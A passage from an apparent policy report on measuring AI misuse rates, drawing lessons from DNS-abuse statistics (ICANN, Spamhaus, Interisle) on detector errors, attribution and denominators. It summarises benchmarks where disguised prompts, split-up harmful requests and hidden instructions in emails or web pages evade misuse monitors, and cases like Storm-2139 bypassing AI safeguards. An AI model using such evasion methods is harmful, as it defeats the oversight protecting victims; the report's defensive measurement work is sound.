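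Reviewing flagged cases does not measure a detector's sensitivity. If the provider only knows that its detector catches between 45% and 99% of misuse, as in the earlier example with one missed case in 50,000, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.22%. If the labelled cases used to measure sensitivity all came from an older detector, they are probably the ones that are easy to detect, and the new detector's sensitivity will look too high.

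Reviewers make mistakes too. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians judging ChatGPT's answers in conversations about mental health agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If reviewers of the invented provider's unflagged conversations wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 500 as misuse, scaling up to ten million conversations would add about 20,000 false cases to the estimate of missed misuse. That is more than all the real misuse. A second reviewer should therefore check every case that the first one marks.

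Using one set of detector error rates for every company can make comparisons between them badly wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge scored 0.38 at marking one model's answers and 0.09 at marking the other's, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct ranking.

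The same could happen to AI providers. If two companies run the same detector and each flags 0.30% of its traffic, assuming a specificity of 99.8% for both gives each an estimated true rate of 0.13%. But if the detector wrongly flags less of the second company's legitimate traffic, so that its specificity there is 99.9%, that company's true rate is twice the first's. Each provider therefore needs a labelled sample from its own traffic.

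### Two changes in ICANN's figures

In February 2024 the number of reported domains in DAAR, ICANN's measurement system at the time, jumped. That October, ICANN (2024) explained that some of the rise was natural, but that Spamhaus had also begun keeping certain domains on its list for longer. Spamhaus had decided on this change in late 2023, after noticing criminals reusing a group of domains for malicious name servers.

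A list that adds 1,000 domains a day and drops each after 30 days holds 30,000 domains. If its maker keeps them for 90 days instead, the list will grow to 90,000 while still adding only 1,000 a day. This growth would normally take weeks, and ICANN's researchers might have recognised it as gradual. But because of how ICANN's contractor collected the data, all the retained domains arrived in one batch in February, which looked like a sudden wave of abuse.

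ICANN did not say how much of the jump each cause explained. Part of the increase was probably real, because the DNS Abuse Institute's *Compass Report April 2024* (2024), part of a separate project that does not use Spamhaus, also found more phishing and malware in February than in January.

Nobody had hidden the change from ICANN. Spamhaus's customers mostly want to block spam, and ICANN's researchers explain that list makers have little reason to announce a new retention period to the few people who study trends. Some lists change every fifteen minutes, and their makers do not keep detailed histories. ICANN had to compare its own copies of the lists with its contractor's and the list makers' to reconstruct what had happened. It then issued corrected reports for January and February and kept the old versions available.

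Two years earlier, ICANN's *The Last Four years in Retrospect* (Tajalizadehkhoob and Weinstein, 2022) had found that the number of listed domains under generic endings fell between October 2017 and January 2022, while the total number of registered names grew. By early 2022, fewer than 1% of names under the newer endings and about 0.5% of names under older endings such as .com were listed. Two months later, ICANN (2022) announced in a press release headline that DNS abuse was "Trending Downward Globally".

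Tajalizadehkhoob and Weinstein had noted that Spamhaus's spam data contributed significantly to the decline, but left the reasons to future research. Spammers might have bought fewer domains or switched to methods that don't need domains, or Spamhaus might have listed fewer of the domains they bought. John McCormac, who compiles statistics on domain names, favoured the view that the decline was real, and suggested in a message to an ICANN mailing list that it might be connected with a fall in bulk registrations (McCormac, 2022).

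*DNS abuse trends* (2022), published by APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, includes a version of the chart without spam. In that version, the counts in 2022 were at or below their 2017 levels, even though there were more domain names. This is evidence that the rate of listed phishing, malware and botnet domains fell. But much of the drop in the original chart came from one category on one company's list, so the evidence doesn't support treating the whole drop as a drop in crime.

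### The same users and a different rate

An AI provider's measured misuse rate can change for the same reasons. Suppose misuse stays at 0.125% of the invented provider's conversations each month while its engineers adjust the detector.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 99.8% | 0.30% |
| Original with a lower threshold | 90% | 99.5% | 0.61% |
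| Original with a higher threshold | 65% | 99.9% | 0.18% |
| New, better classifier | 90% | 99.9% | 0.21% |

The threshold is the score at which a classifier flags a conversation. Lowering it catches more misuse and doubles the flagged share, mostly with false positives. The better classifier catches as much misuse as the lower threshold, but its flagged share is almost a third below the original. A reader who saw only the flagged shares would conclude that misuse had fallen. Even well-meant improvements can therefore mislead readers, and a provider may also change a threshold because it wants a lower number.

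A new AI model can also change the measured misuse rate, even if the detector stays the same. If the detector checks the model's answers, a model that writes longer replies or discusses the dangers of a request at length may set it off more often. If the new model refuses more requests, some users will reword them and try again, which will raise the count of flagged messages.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that because such events are rare, small differences in measurement could have a large effect on the estimated rate, and that future figures might not be directly comparable with past ones.

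### How accurate misuse detectors are

Independent researchers have tested detectors that anyone can buy or download. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn ran the best-known test, BELLS, in January and February 2025 and reported it in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025). They assembled 990 prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions, for example by encoding the text or wrapping a request in a story. Five specialised products and six general chat models judged whether each prompt was harmful.

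| Detector | Harmful prompts caught, asked directly | Harmful prompts caught, disguised | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

Mariaccia and colleagues' summary table swaps the headings of its first two columns, but their detailed results by type of harm and their discussion fit only the order given here. LLM Guard detected typical jailbreak phrasing but missed plain requests for help with a crime. Asking a general chat model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than using most of the specialised products.

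GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% is far too high for measuring a misuse rate. If 0.125% of conversations were misuse, about fourteen of every fifteen it flagged would be harmless. The test is also too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough, because it included only 330 harmless prompts. Even a detector that flagged none of them, such as LLM Guard, could have a false positive rate of almost 1%.

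Sensitivity also varied by type of harm. Lakera Guard caught 90% of direct requests about malware and hacking but 63% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though each percentage is based on about thirty prompts. A provider's overall sensitivity can therefore change when its users switch from one kind of misuse to another, so the correction should use separate figures for each category.

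BELLS tested detectors on single prompts without answers, and all the models it tested are now several generations old. Mariaccia and colleagues expected newer models to do better. They also could not test the detectors that the large AI companies use internally and rely on for their published figures.

Misuse of agents is harder to detect because the harm may be spread over many steps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), using about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, a stranger hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They tried 17 arrangements of monitors, which scored each step for suspicion, and set the threshold so that a monitor flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

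One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it. It caught 95.6% of the split-up requests but did no better than chance on hidden instructions, because the user in those cases had done nothing suspicious. Another monitor read the same conversation but judged only what the agent was doing, and it caught 94.3% of the split-up requests and 99.7% of the hidden instructions. The wording of a monitor's instructions can therefore change its sensitivity to one kind of misuse from chance level to nearly perfect.

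The monitors did poorly when an agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent declined at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Such a flag is correct when counting attempts at misuse but is a false positive when counting harmful answers. A provider that uses one detector for both counts needs to measure its specificity separately for each, or a model that refuses often will appear to have supplied many harmful answers.

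A 10% false positive rate may suit a study that compares monitors, but in real traffic with 0.125% misuse, about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is much rarer in the world than in their transcripts, and therefore avoid accuracy measures that depend on how common it is. They also used one AI model to write all the agents' actions, so results on real users may differ.

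### Keeping the rate comparable

Alongside its live detector, a provider could run a frozen version with a fixed threshold on a random sample of conversations every month. The live detector would handle blocking and bans, and engineers could improve it at any time. The frozen version would be used only for measurement, so offenders could not learn its weaknesses by seeing what it blocked. If it flagged a larger share of conversations than before, the provider could rule out a change in the detector as the cause.

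However, criminals who learn to evade the live detector will probably evade the frozen version too, so the frozen version will slowly become less sensitive. The provider should therefore measure its errors again each year and replace it when they grow too large. The old and new frozen versions should run side by side for a few months so that readers can connect the two series. Pinterest does a similar check when it updates the model that helps it choose what to sample, confirming that the old and new versions lead to the same estimate.

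Rerunning a new classifier on old samples helps separate changes in the classifier from changes in misuse. Suppose a provider adopts a better classifier on 1 April, and the flagged share falls from 0.30% in March to 0.22% in April. If the new classifier flags 0.21% of a stored March sample, then the share rose slightly by the new classifier's measure. Pinterest relabels older samples when its policies or prompts change, and also relabels the current sample before accepting a sudden rise as real. An AI provider would have to keep a small, secure store of conversations to do this, and some customers' contracts forbid storing them. For those customers, it can run both classifiers on live traffic during the changeover.

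Old conversations cannot show the effect of a new AI model, because they contain only the old model's answers. A provider could instead give the new model to a random half of its users for a few weeks and compare the share of conversations flagged in each group. Because the assignment is random, any large difference would come from the model and not from the users.

All providers should also run their detectors on a common set of labelled conversations, held by an outside body. The results would show which detectors find the same fraud or malware cases and which miss them. The body would need to keep most of the set secret and refresh it, because providers could otherwise train their detectors on it. Mariaccia and colleagues withhold most of BELLS for this reason. A few hundred cases in each category would be enough to compare sensitivity. Specificity should still be measured on each provider's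 own traffic, because of the problem Fiedler found.

The last remedy is the easiest. Each provider should publish a dated log of changes to its detectors, thresholds, models, definitions and retention periods, with the share of the same conversations flagged before and after each change. An entry might read: "1 April: new classifier. March sample: 0.30% with the old version, 0.21% with the new." ICANN now advises anyone who measures abuse with blocklists to keep logs, set alerts for unusual growth and track how long entries stay listed. A company worried about helping offenders could publish each entry a month late and leave out the threshold.

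## Deciding which provider a case belongs to

After correcting for detection errors, a researcher still has to decide which provider each case counts against. Public records name every domain's registrar, but some listed domains were registered legitimately and compromised later, which the registrar could not have prevented when it sold the name. Researchers who compare registrars therefore try to count only malicious registrations.

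### Telling a criminal's domain from a hacked one

Interisle relies mainly on three tests:

- Age: a blocklist added the domain within 90 days of its registration. Criminals tend to use phishing domains within days, and most sites that new have not been online long enough for anyone to hack them.
- Wording: the name contains a word such as "login" or "security", a brand such as "whatsapp", or a close misspelling of either.
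- Batches: the buyer registered other names at the same registrar at about the same time, with the same nameservers, or the names follow a pattern such as a run of numbers.

The age test misses domains that criminals deliberately leave idle. For example, list makers took more than 90 days to flag most of GMO's cheap .bond names, so only the other two tests could catch them. Among the domains that Mashood and Nabeel classified as attacker-created, a tenth were more than 403 days old when security tools first flagged them.

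A longer limit catches more of these but also includes more hacked sites. Mashood and Nabeel set theirs at three years. They classed 162,129 domains as compromised, 157,707 of them only because of their age. Nearly 200,000 of their attacker-created domains had no usable registration date, but leaving those out lowers the attacker-created share only from 89.3% to about 88%.

The wording of domain names can also mislead. When Mashood and Nabeel looked for impersonated brands, Logitech came second with 5,900 domains, but they had searched for "logi", which also occurs in "login" and "logistics". Such a loose test could classify a hacked logistics company's domain as registered by a criminal. The batch test can instead miss criminal registrations. Interisle calls a set of listed domains a bulk registration only if it has at least ten names, with no more than ten minutes between consecutive purchases,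 so a buyer can avoid the test by waiting longer between purchases.

KOR Labs uses an automated classifier for NetBeacon's figures instead. According to eco's *topDNS Best Practice Series* (2025), the classifier collects screenshots, page fingerprints and technical records for each listed address, then combines several indicators to decide whether the domain is malicious or compromised. *COMAR* (Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of the same type that used 38 features and reached 97% accuracy with 2.5% false positives. Those figures do not show how accurate NetBeacon's classifier is, because KOR Labs built it independently of that work.

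A classifier that needs evidence from the page cannot classify a page that is hidden from it. At eco's webinar, Maroofi described fake road-toll pages that appeared only to visitors in particular US states. According to the DNS Abuse Institute's *DNSAI Compass* (2023), KOR Labs labels a domain "uncategorized" when it cannot collect enough evidence. The institute's registrar tables include only domains labelled malicious, so a registrar whose criminal customers hide their pages well can look better than it should.

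Estimates of the share of phishing domains that were registered maliciously differ, even within one firm. Rose and Aaron, in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, wrote that Interisle, NetBeacon and KOR Labs were finding 85% to 90% of listed phishing domains to be malicious registrations. But Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) put the share at 77%, and its *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) put it at about three quarters in recent years.

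The 98% in Interisle's study of 2025 registrations is higher partly because of how Interisle chose the domains. Every name was less than seventeen months old, so few owners had time to build a site worth hacking. Interisle also left out names that Spamhaus marks as legitimate but abused. The choice of lists can also affect the figure. *Study highlights characteristics of compromised and maliciously registered domain names*, from the French national registry Afnic, warns that some lists may be better at finding suspicious names and others at finding hacked sites.

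If 90% of listed phishing domains were registered maliciously, 100 of every 1,000 belong to innocent owners whose sites were hacked, and at 77% the number rises to 230. A registrar with many long-standing customers will have more hacked sites than one that sells mostly to new buyers, so multiplying every registrar's total by the same percentage would be unfair to the first.

### Domains with thousands of users

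Some legitimate domains serve thousands of separate users. Google's web.app gives developers free addresses such as example.web.app, and a link shortener such as bitly.com turns long addresses into short ones on its own domain. A phisher can use either service without buying a domain.

The DNS Abuse Institute calls these "special domains". They also include file-sharing services such as docs.google.com and services that give a fixed name to a home computer whose internet address keeps changing. KOR Labs removes them from the blocklist data before counting, because suspending one would cut off all its honest users. KOR Labs maintains the list of special domains by hand, and the institute says keeping it complete is difficult. Until someone adds a new service to the list, its domain can count against the registrar that sold it.

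If a list includes such a domain, Interisle counts it once, however many addresses under it criminals have used. This prevents greatly inflated counts. The institute found one domain on a blocklist more than 70,000 times because the site generated a new web address for every visit. Dawson objected on CircleID to counting such a domain even once. A single entry hardly matters to a registrar with hundreds of thousands of listed names, but it could matter to a registrar with three.

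Counting each domain once also hides how much abuse takes place on a free host, since a host with 5,000 phishing pages adds no more to the total than a host with one. Free hosts need a separate ranking that counts pages or customers instead of domains. AI providers have the same problem when they count banned accounts, because a single account may belong to an app with a million users.

### One company with 501 registrars

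An accreditation is ICANN's permission to sell domain names, and one company can hold many. Interisle published its 2025 results both by accreditation and by corporate family. The table shows the four families where comparing the two is most instructive, with each company's rank in brackets.

| Company | Accreditations | Listed domains at its most-listed registrar | Listed domains, whole company | Share of new domains listed at that registrar | Share, whole company |
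|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NameCheap | 2 | 816,805 (3rd) | 1,161,111 (1st) | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Gname | 501 | 997,771 (2nd) | 1,036,853 (2nd) | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Dynadot | 24 | 1,029,018 (1st) | 1,029,282 (3rd) | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 357,398 (7th) | 475,397 (7th) | 33.7% | 17.1% |

NameCheap moves from third place to first when its count includes Spaceship, a registrar it also owns, which had 344,306 listed domains. Combining them is reasonable because the company does so itself. *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025* (Levy, 2026) relays a single set of figures from the company's abuse team for both registrars. They received 432,796 phishing reports, of which the team confirmed 27%.

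Combining a company's registrars can also hide a problem at one of them. Lists flagged 40.2% of new names at Gname's main registrar but only about 6% at its other 500 accreditations, a figure calculated by subtracting the main registrar from the company's total. Alibaba's figure of 17.1% is an average of Dominet, where lists flagged a third of new names, and HiChina, where they flagged only 6.8%.

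The DNS Abuse Institute reports by accreditation. It argues that companies may use their accreditations differently, for instance by putting all new domain sales through one, and that it could attribute abuse to the wrong owner if it missed the sale of an accreditation. Interisle replies, in effect, that registrars with the same parent company often share its sales and abuse staff. Both arguments are sound, so it is best to publish one table by accreditation and one by parent company, though only the company-wide total stays the same if a company splits its business among more accreditations.

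AI companies should also report misuse rates both company-wide and for each product. One company may run a chatbot, an API and an assistant inside its other products, with different safeguards on each. For example, a company-wide rate could have hidden the fact that the January restrictions on Grok's images applied on X but not in Grok's own app.

### Who could have acted on an AI case

Interisle lists each malicious name under its domain ending and again under its registrar, but never adds the two tables together. AI cases need similar treatment, because up to three companies may be involved in one answer. The developer trains the model, the operator runs it on its own or rented machines and returns the answer, and an app company or other reseller may deal with the user. Every hosted answer has one operator, so an industry total should count only the operators' cases.

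| Situation | Who could have acted | Who counts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal opens an account | Operator | Operator |
| A criminal uses a stolen API key | Operator, and the customer who lost the key | Operator, on a separate line for stolen access |
| A criminal uses an app built on another company's model | App company and operator | Operator, with a note that it came through an app |
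| A criminal uses a model through a cloud platform | Cloud platform, and the developer if it sees the records | Whichever company runs the model |
| A criminal uses an open-weight model on a hosting service | Hosting service | Hosting service |
| A criminal runs an open-weight model at home | Developer, before release only | Nobody; the case goes on an unassigned list |
| One operation uses several providers | Each provider, for its own part | Each operator, for its own answers |

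The company that supplied the answer should count the case even if another company stopped the misuse. NetBeacon's figures for how fast abuse ends show the confusion that can otherwise arise. They are listed under registrars' names, but the DNS Abuse Institute acknowledges that a web host or registry may have ended the abuse.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a password that a program sends with each request to a model. Developers sometimes publish their keys by accident, and thieves collect them. In January 2025 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group that it later named Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used customer credentials found on public websites to get into AI services, bypassed their safeguards, and resold access with instructions. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The group's software could send requests to DALL-E, an image model that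 OpenAI had developed and Microsoft ran for its cloud customers.

Under the rules in the table, Microsoft would count those images in its own figures because it was the operator, a separate table would list OpenAI as the developer, and the customers would not count as offenders. An operator can refuse one request and leave the customer's account open, whereas a registrar can only switch off the whole domain. That is why the images would count against Microsoft even though the criminal got in with a stolen key, while a registrar isn't blamed for a hacked website.

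Reporting stolen access on a separate line is still useful. If harmful answers double because thieves have found more keys, stricter identity checks on new customers will not help, but searching public code for leaked keys might.

Operators can use the domain researchers' tests to tell a stolen key from a criminal's own account, but the age test will misclassify some cases, as it does with domains. A criminal can leave a new account idle for a year, and a thief can steal a key on a customer's second day. Better evidence would be a sudden change in the country, volume and subject of the requests, or the same unusual prompts arriving through several unrelated customers' keys.

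Offenders will also claim that someone stole their key. An operator should accept the claim only if someone other than the customer provides evidence of the theft, or if the customer reported it before the operator raised the matter. The operator would put other cases in a third category, for accounts whose true user is unknown. Without that category, an operator could count awkward cases as stolen keys by accepting customers' claims without evidence.

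### Apps and cloud platforms

Many registrars sell through resellers and have no direct contact with the buyer. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) notes that such a registrar is responsible for the domain but has very little information about the customer. An AI provider whose model runs in someone else's app is in a similar position. It may see a request for a bank notice without knowing that the user joined an hour ago and has asked for forty others.

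The operator should count the answer because it can apply one detector and one definition to all the apps it serves. Small app companies may have no detector, so much of the misuse would go uncounted if they did the counting. The app company can help by sending a random code for each user with every request. The operator could then see whether one person or fifty had asked for the phishing emails, and the app company could close the accounts responsible without disturbing its other users. An app company that publishes its own misuse rate would include the same cases, so adding its figure to the operator's would count them twice.

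Cloud platforms make it harder to compare developers. Anthropic's models are available through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as from Anthropic itself, and a developer may not see what a cloud platform's customers ask. Suppose a developer's own service handles 8 million conversations and gives 80 harmful answers, while two cloud platforms running the same model together handle 12 million conversations and give 240. Based on its own service, the developer would report 0.1 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations, but the model's rate across all three services is 0.16.

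There is a strong case for showing the 0.16 under the developer's name, because the developer trained the model to refuse or comply. This works only if the cloud platforms report too. If they don't, the developer should label its figure "own service only" and, if it knows, give the share of the model's use that the figure covers.

### One operation, several providers

Interisle points to two domains in one of FUNNULL's number sequences, 12529.loan and 12538.loans, which were registered 27 days apart through different registrars. Each registrar counts the names it sold, and investigators who have seen the whole pattern link the names afterwards.

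In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used language models from at least two companies to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The criminal used one model mainly to write attack tools and another for help moving through a network after breaking in. Amazon learned this from files the criminal had left exposed on a server, and it did not name the providers.

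Each provider in such a case could see only its own part of the activity. One would have seen someone writing software to scan and log in to network equipment, as security staff also do, and might reasonably have classified the case as undetermined. The other may have received details of a victim's network, which is much stronger evidence of a crime. Each should classify and count its own exchanges using a shared definition, and reopen an undetermined case if an outside investigator supplies the missing evidence.

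When an operation uses several providers, whoever links its parts should give it a reference number that every provider involved attaches to its cases. A public list of operations can then count it once, while each provider's total still includes all of its own answers. Splitting one case between two providers would be a mistake, because a provider's total would fall whenever its offenders also opened an account with a competitor.

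### Open weights and other cases nobody can assign

Misuse of open-weight models is sometimes visible to the service running them. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware, probably the work of Russian military hackers, that used an AI model to write commands for searching an infected computer. The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which the malware reached through the website Hugging Face. A service that answers such requests has records of them and can refuse them, so it should count the case as any other operator would, with Alibaba listed as the developer.

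If the hackers had run the model on their own machine, the developer could have acted only before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. A skilled user can often undo the refusals with further training. The number of downloads also doesn't measure use, since one person may never open the model and another may copy it to a thousand machines.

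Open-weight developers could look safer than they are if misuse rates count only conversations on their own services. Suppose Company A offers its model only through its own service, which gives 100 harmful answers in ten million conversations, or 0.1 per 10,000. Company C runs a small service that gives five harmful answers in one million conversations, or 0.05 per 10,000, and also lets anyone download its model. C's rate is half of A's, but it leaves out misuse of downloaded copies, and anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to download the model instead of using C's service.

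C's figure should therefore be labeled "hosted service only", and the entry for the downloaded model should read "not measured" rather than zero. Rankings should compare only hosted services. Closed providers should also mark their unrecorded conversations as "not measured".

Researchers can still compare open and closed models by giving all of them the same harmful requests and recording how many they answer. For open models, they should repeat the test after removing the refusals, since criminals can do that. The results would show what each model can supply but not how often people misuse it, so researchers should report them alongside the misuse rate and not use them to fill the gap in it.

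In some cases of harm, no one will know which model was used. An outside body could keep a public list of these unassigned cases, with the evidence for each, but it should not divide them among companies by size. Suppose police examine 1,000 frauds that involved an AI model, and trace 300 to Company A and 100 to Company B. Dividing the other 600 in the same proportion would raise A's total to 750. But if A and B searched their records for the texts used in those 600 frauds and found nothing, most of the texts probably came from other sources, including downloaded models. A would be blamed for 450 more frauds only because its own cases were easy to trace.

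A company that deletes conversations after 30 days will find fewer old cases in its records than one that keeps them for two years, and would look better as a result. Each company should therefore state the dates its search covered. Cases from outside those dates should stay on the unassigned list, with a note that the company could not check them against its records.

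## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

Calculating a misuse rate requires choosing which cases to count and which measure of size to divide by. Changing only the measure of size can make a domain ending look 37 times worse than .com instead of six times worse.

### Web addresses, attacks and domains

The DNS Research Federation's *DNS as a vector for phishing attacks* counted the same reports from January to March 2023 in three ways. The source lists contained 1,309,759 web addresses. Counting all addresses with the same host name (such as login.example.com) as one attack gave 256,538 attacks. Excluding link shorteners, free subdomain services and addresses without a domain name, then counting each remaining domain once, gave 91,154 domains.

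One domain, which imitated Absa Bank, accounted for 625,677 of the web addresses, nearly half. The number of addresses also depends on the list makers, who often stop collecting them once they recognise an attack. Even the trend depended on what was counted, since the number of web addresses fell sharply by March while the number of attacks rose.

Counting domains avoids this inflation but leaves out a lot of phishing. About 36% of the attacks used free subdomain services. Criminals ran 32,433 attacks through one of them, duckdns.org, without adding to the domain count. A fall in phishing domains may therefore mean only that phishers have moved to free services.

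Registrars prefer to count domains. EuroDNS points out that one domain can serve dozens of phishing pages, even though the registrar sold it only once. Counting domains is a fair way to judge a registrar, but the number of attacks is closer to what the public experiences. Researchers can use more than one measure. According to eco's *How is DNS abuse actually measured?* (2025), KOR Labs examines websites at several levels, including the registered domain and the full host name.

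AI providers also have to choose what to count. Suppose a fraudster's script asks a model for 5,000 versions of one scam email. The provider could record 5,000 harmful answers, one abusive account or one fraud. The number of answers measures how much harmful text the model supplied, and the number of accounts measures how many customers misused it. If the provider publishes only the number of answers, readers could mistake one script for widespread misuse.

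### Cases open today and cases added

ICANN's Domain Metrica shows how many domains are on its blocklists on a given day, after removing those that no longer work. Interisle counts how many domains the lists added over a period. As Spamhaus's longer retention period showed, the daily figure also depends on how long each domain stays listed:

Cases open on a given day = new cases per day × average number of days each stays open

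Suppose criminals buy 100 domains a day from one registrar, and each stays on the lists for 3 days. They buy 10 a day from another registrar, and each stays for 30 days. A daily count would show 300 listed domains at each registrar. But over a month the first sold 3,000 domains to criminals and the second sold 300.

Interisle argues that ICANN's method hides this turnover and makes abuse look steady when it is not. Domain Metrica's yearly charts, which plot a median for each month, may smooth the figures further. If these are medians of the daily totals, a ten-day campaign will barely affect them.

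The daily count is still useful. If list makers remove domains promptly once they are harmless, the count shows how many dangerous domains people could visit that day, and a registrar can lower it by suspending domains faster. Interisle's count can't show this, because it treats a domain that lasted an hour the same as one that lasted a month.

Researchers can also measure separately how often abuse occurs and how long it lasts. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) did this for web hosts in the Netherlands, after the Dutch police asked the researchers which hosts were the worst. The two measures were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.38), although the researchers could calculate duration from only two of their data sources. Some hosts had a lot of abuse but removed it quickly. The researchers called the host with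 the most abuse for its size "probably negligent" only after finding that it was also among the slowest to remove it.

An AI provider should likewise report how many accounts misused its service during the month and how long each stayed open after first receiving a harmful answer. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year do not show how many abusive accounts remained open or for how long.

### New domains or all domains

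The usual measure of a registrar's or registry's size is its domains under management, the number it holds at a given time. Interisle instead divides by the number of new domains, since criminals rarely renew theirs. The table uses Interisle's data for 2025, but I calculated the rates in the last row.

| | .com | .bond | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious domains registered in 2025 | 1,927,917 | 514,197 | |
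| All domains registered in 2025 | 39,469,949 | 1,701,566 | |
| Malicious share of new domains | 4.9% | 30.2% | .bond, by 6 times |
| Domains under management, December 2025 | 164.6 million | 1,185,926 | |
| Malicious registrations as a share of domains under management | 1.2% | 43% | .bond, by 37 times |

Owners renew about three quarters of .com domains each year, so most of the 164.6 million .com domains are older ones, which lower the year's abuse rate. Owners renewed only 0.5% of .bond domains in 2025, and almost no .bond domains are older.

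The 43% is 514,197 malicious domains divided by the fewer than 1.2 million .bond domains that existed at the end of the year. It is not the share of .bond domains that were dangerous in December. Registrants created 1.7 million .bond domains during the year, and more than 515,000 of those were gone by the end of it. Some of the deleted domains may be among the malicious ones, in which case they count in the numerator but not in the denominator.

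This mismatch can produce a rate above 100%. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Domain Registrars, May 1, 2025*, which covers the twelve months to April 2026, lists 272,696 phishing domains at the registrar NiceNIC but only 237,724 domains under management, which gives a "phishing domain score" of 11,471 per 10,000. The score also depends on the length of the period. If abuse were steady, three months of data would give about a quarter of that score.

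The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Interisle found that 4.7% of GoDaddy's new domains in 2025 were malicious, compared with 3.3% of GMO's. Dividing the same malicious domains by all the domains each company manages, using the Cybercrime Information Center's figures, gives 0.9% for GoDaddy and 2.5% for GMO. GoDaddy's rate falls further because it sold 12.4 million domains in 2025 and manages 64 million, while GMO sold 7.3 million and manages only 10 million. Neither ranking is final, because list makers were still adding GMO's cheap .bond domains in spring 2026.

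The numerator and denominator should cover the same things over the same period. New malicious domains divided by all new domains gives the share of sales that went to criminals. Domains blocklisted today divided by all domains today gives the share that is dangerous now. Tajalizadehkhoob and Weinstein used the second rate and found that under 1% of domains were blocklisted in early 2022. Interisle used the first and found 10% for 2025. Much of the gap between those figures comes from the difference in method, so it doesn't show that abuse rose tenfold. The DNS Abuse Institute began comparing malicious domains with both new registrations and domains under management in its tenth report.

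### Registry counts and zone files

Even the number of domains under an ending such as .com depends on the source. Interisle uses the totals that registries report to ICANN. ICANN and KOR Labs count the domains in the zone file, which lists only those that currently work. Interisle says the zone file is sometimes smaller by 6% or more, because it leaves out suspended domains and expired ones awaiting deletion. For December 2025, the .com registry reported 161 million domains in its industry report and 164.6 million to ICANN.

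A 2% difference hardly matters for .com, but the difference can be larger for a registrar that suspends many domains. Suppose a registrar has 100,000 domains, all sold this year, 20,000 of them to criminals, and it suspends all 20,000. Its rate is 20% if researchers divide by the registry's total, but 25% if they divide by the 80,000 domains left in the zone file, so suspending the domains would make the registrar look worse. If researchers also remove suspended domains from the numerator, as ICANN does, the rate is zero. For many country endings, ICANN cannot obtain the zone file, so it can count reports but cannot calculate a rate.

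ICANN's *About M2* notes that abuse rates also differ between domain endings and registrars because endings include "parked" domains, which police or others have taken over and keep at special registrars. An AI provider may similarly leave an abusive account open so that investigators can watch it. It should exclude such accounts from its figures for how quickly it closes accounts and report how many it excluded.

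### Small companies and sudden spikes

Misuse rates are less reliable for small AI providers because they are usually based on fewer cases. If a provider finds 4 cases of misuse in a million conversations, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per million. If it finds 100 cases in the same number of conversations, the range is about 81 to 122 per million.

The usual solution is to leave out small companies. CircleID's *The NameSentry Report* (2013) describes an early ranking of domain endings by abuse per million domains, which included only the 72 endings with more than 100,000 domains. The Cybercrime Information Center includes only registrars with at least 30,000 domains and 25 phishing domains.

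However, a minimum size can hide serious problems. Of the 20 endings with the highest malicious shares in Interisle's study, 17 would fail NameSentry's test, including the four worst. One of them is .locker, where 16,192 of 22,201 new domains were malicious, far too many to be due to chance. A minimum number of cases would be better than a minimum size. AI providers with fewer than 100 cases could publish a range and stay out of any ranking.

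Even 100 cases may come from one offender. Interisle found 10,848 listed .bond domains that GMO had registered in a little over five hours, probably for one buyer. Ranges like those above assume that cases occur independently, so they are too narrow when offenders work in batches.

Because of such spikes, KOR Labs' monthly tables of high rates include a company's name only if it was in the top ten in at least four of the past six months. The DNS Abuse Institute explains that a single campaign can temporarily raise any company's rate. Interisle objects that spikes often last less than four months, so the rule hides where criminals went. AI providers could avoid the dispute by publishing a twelve-month rate for comparisons, with the monthly figures beside it. They should also report what share of the total came from their ten worst accounts, since nine accounts produced a fifth of the confirmed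 cases in Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok.

### How researchers adjusted for the size of web hosts

Web hosts are harder to measure than registrars, because nobody publishes how many customers or websites each has. Noroozian and colleagues estimated each Dutch host's size in three ways:

- the number of internet addresses it controlled
- the number of those addresses that had websites on them
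- the number of domains it hosted

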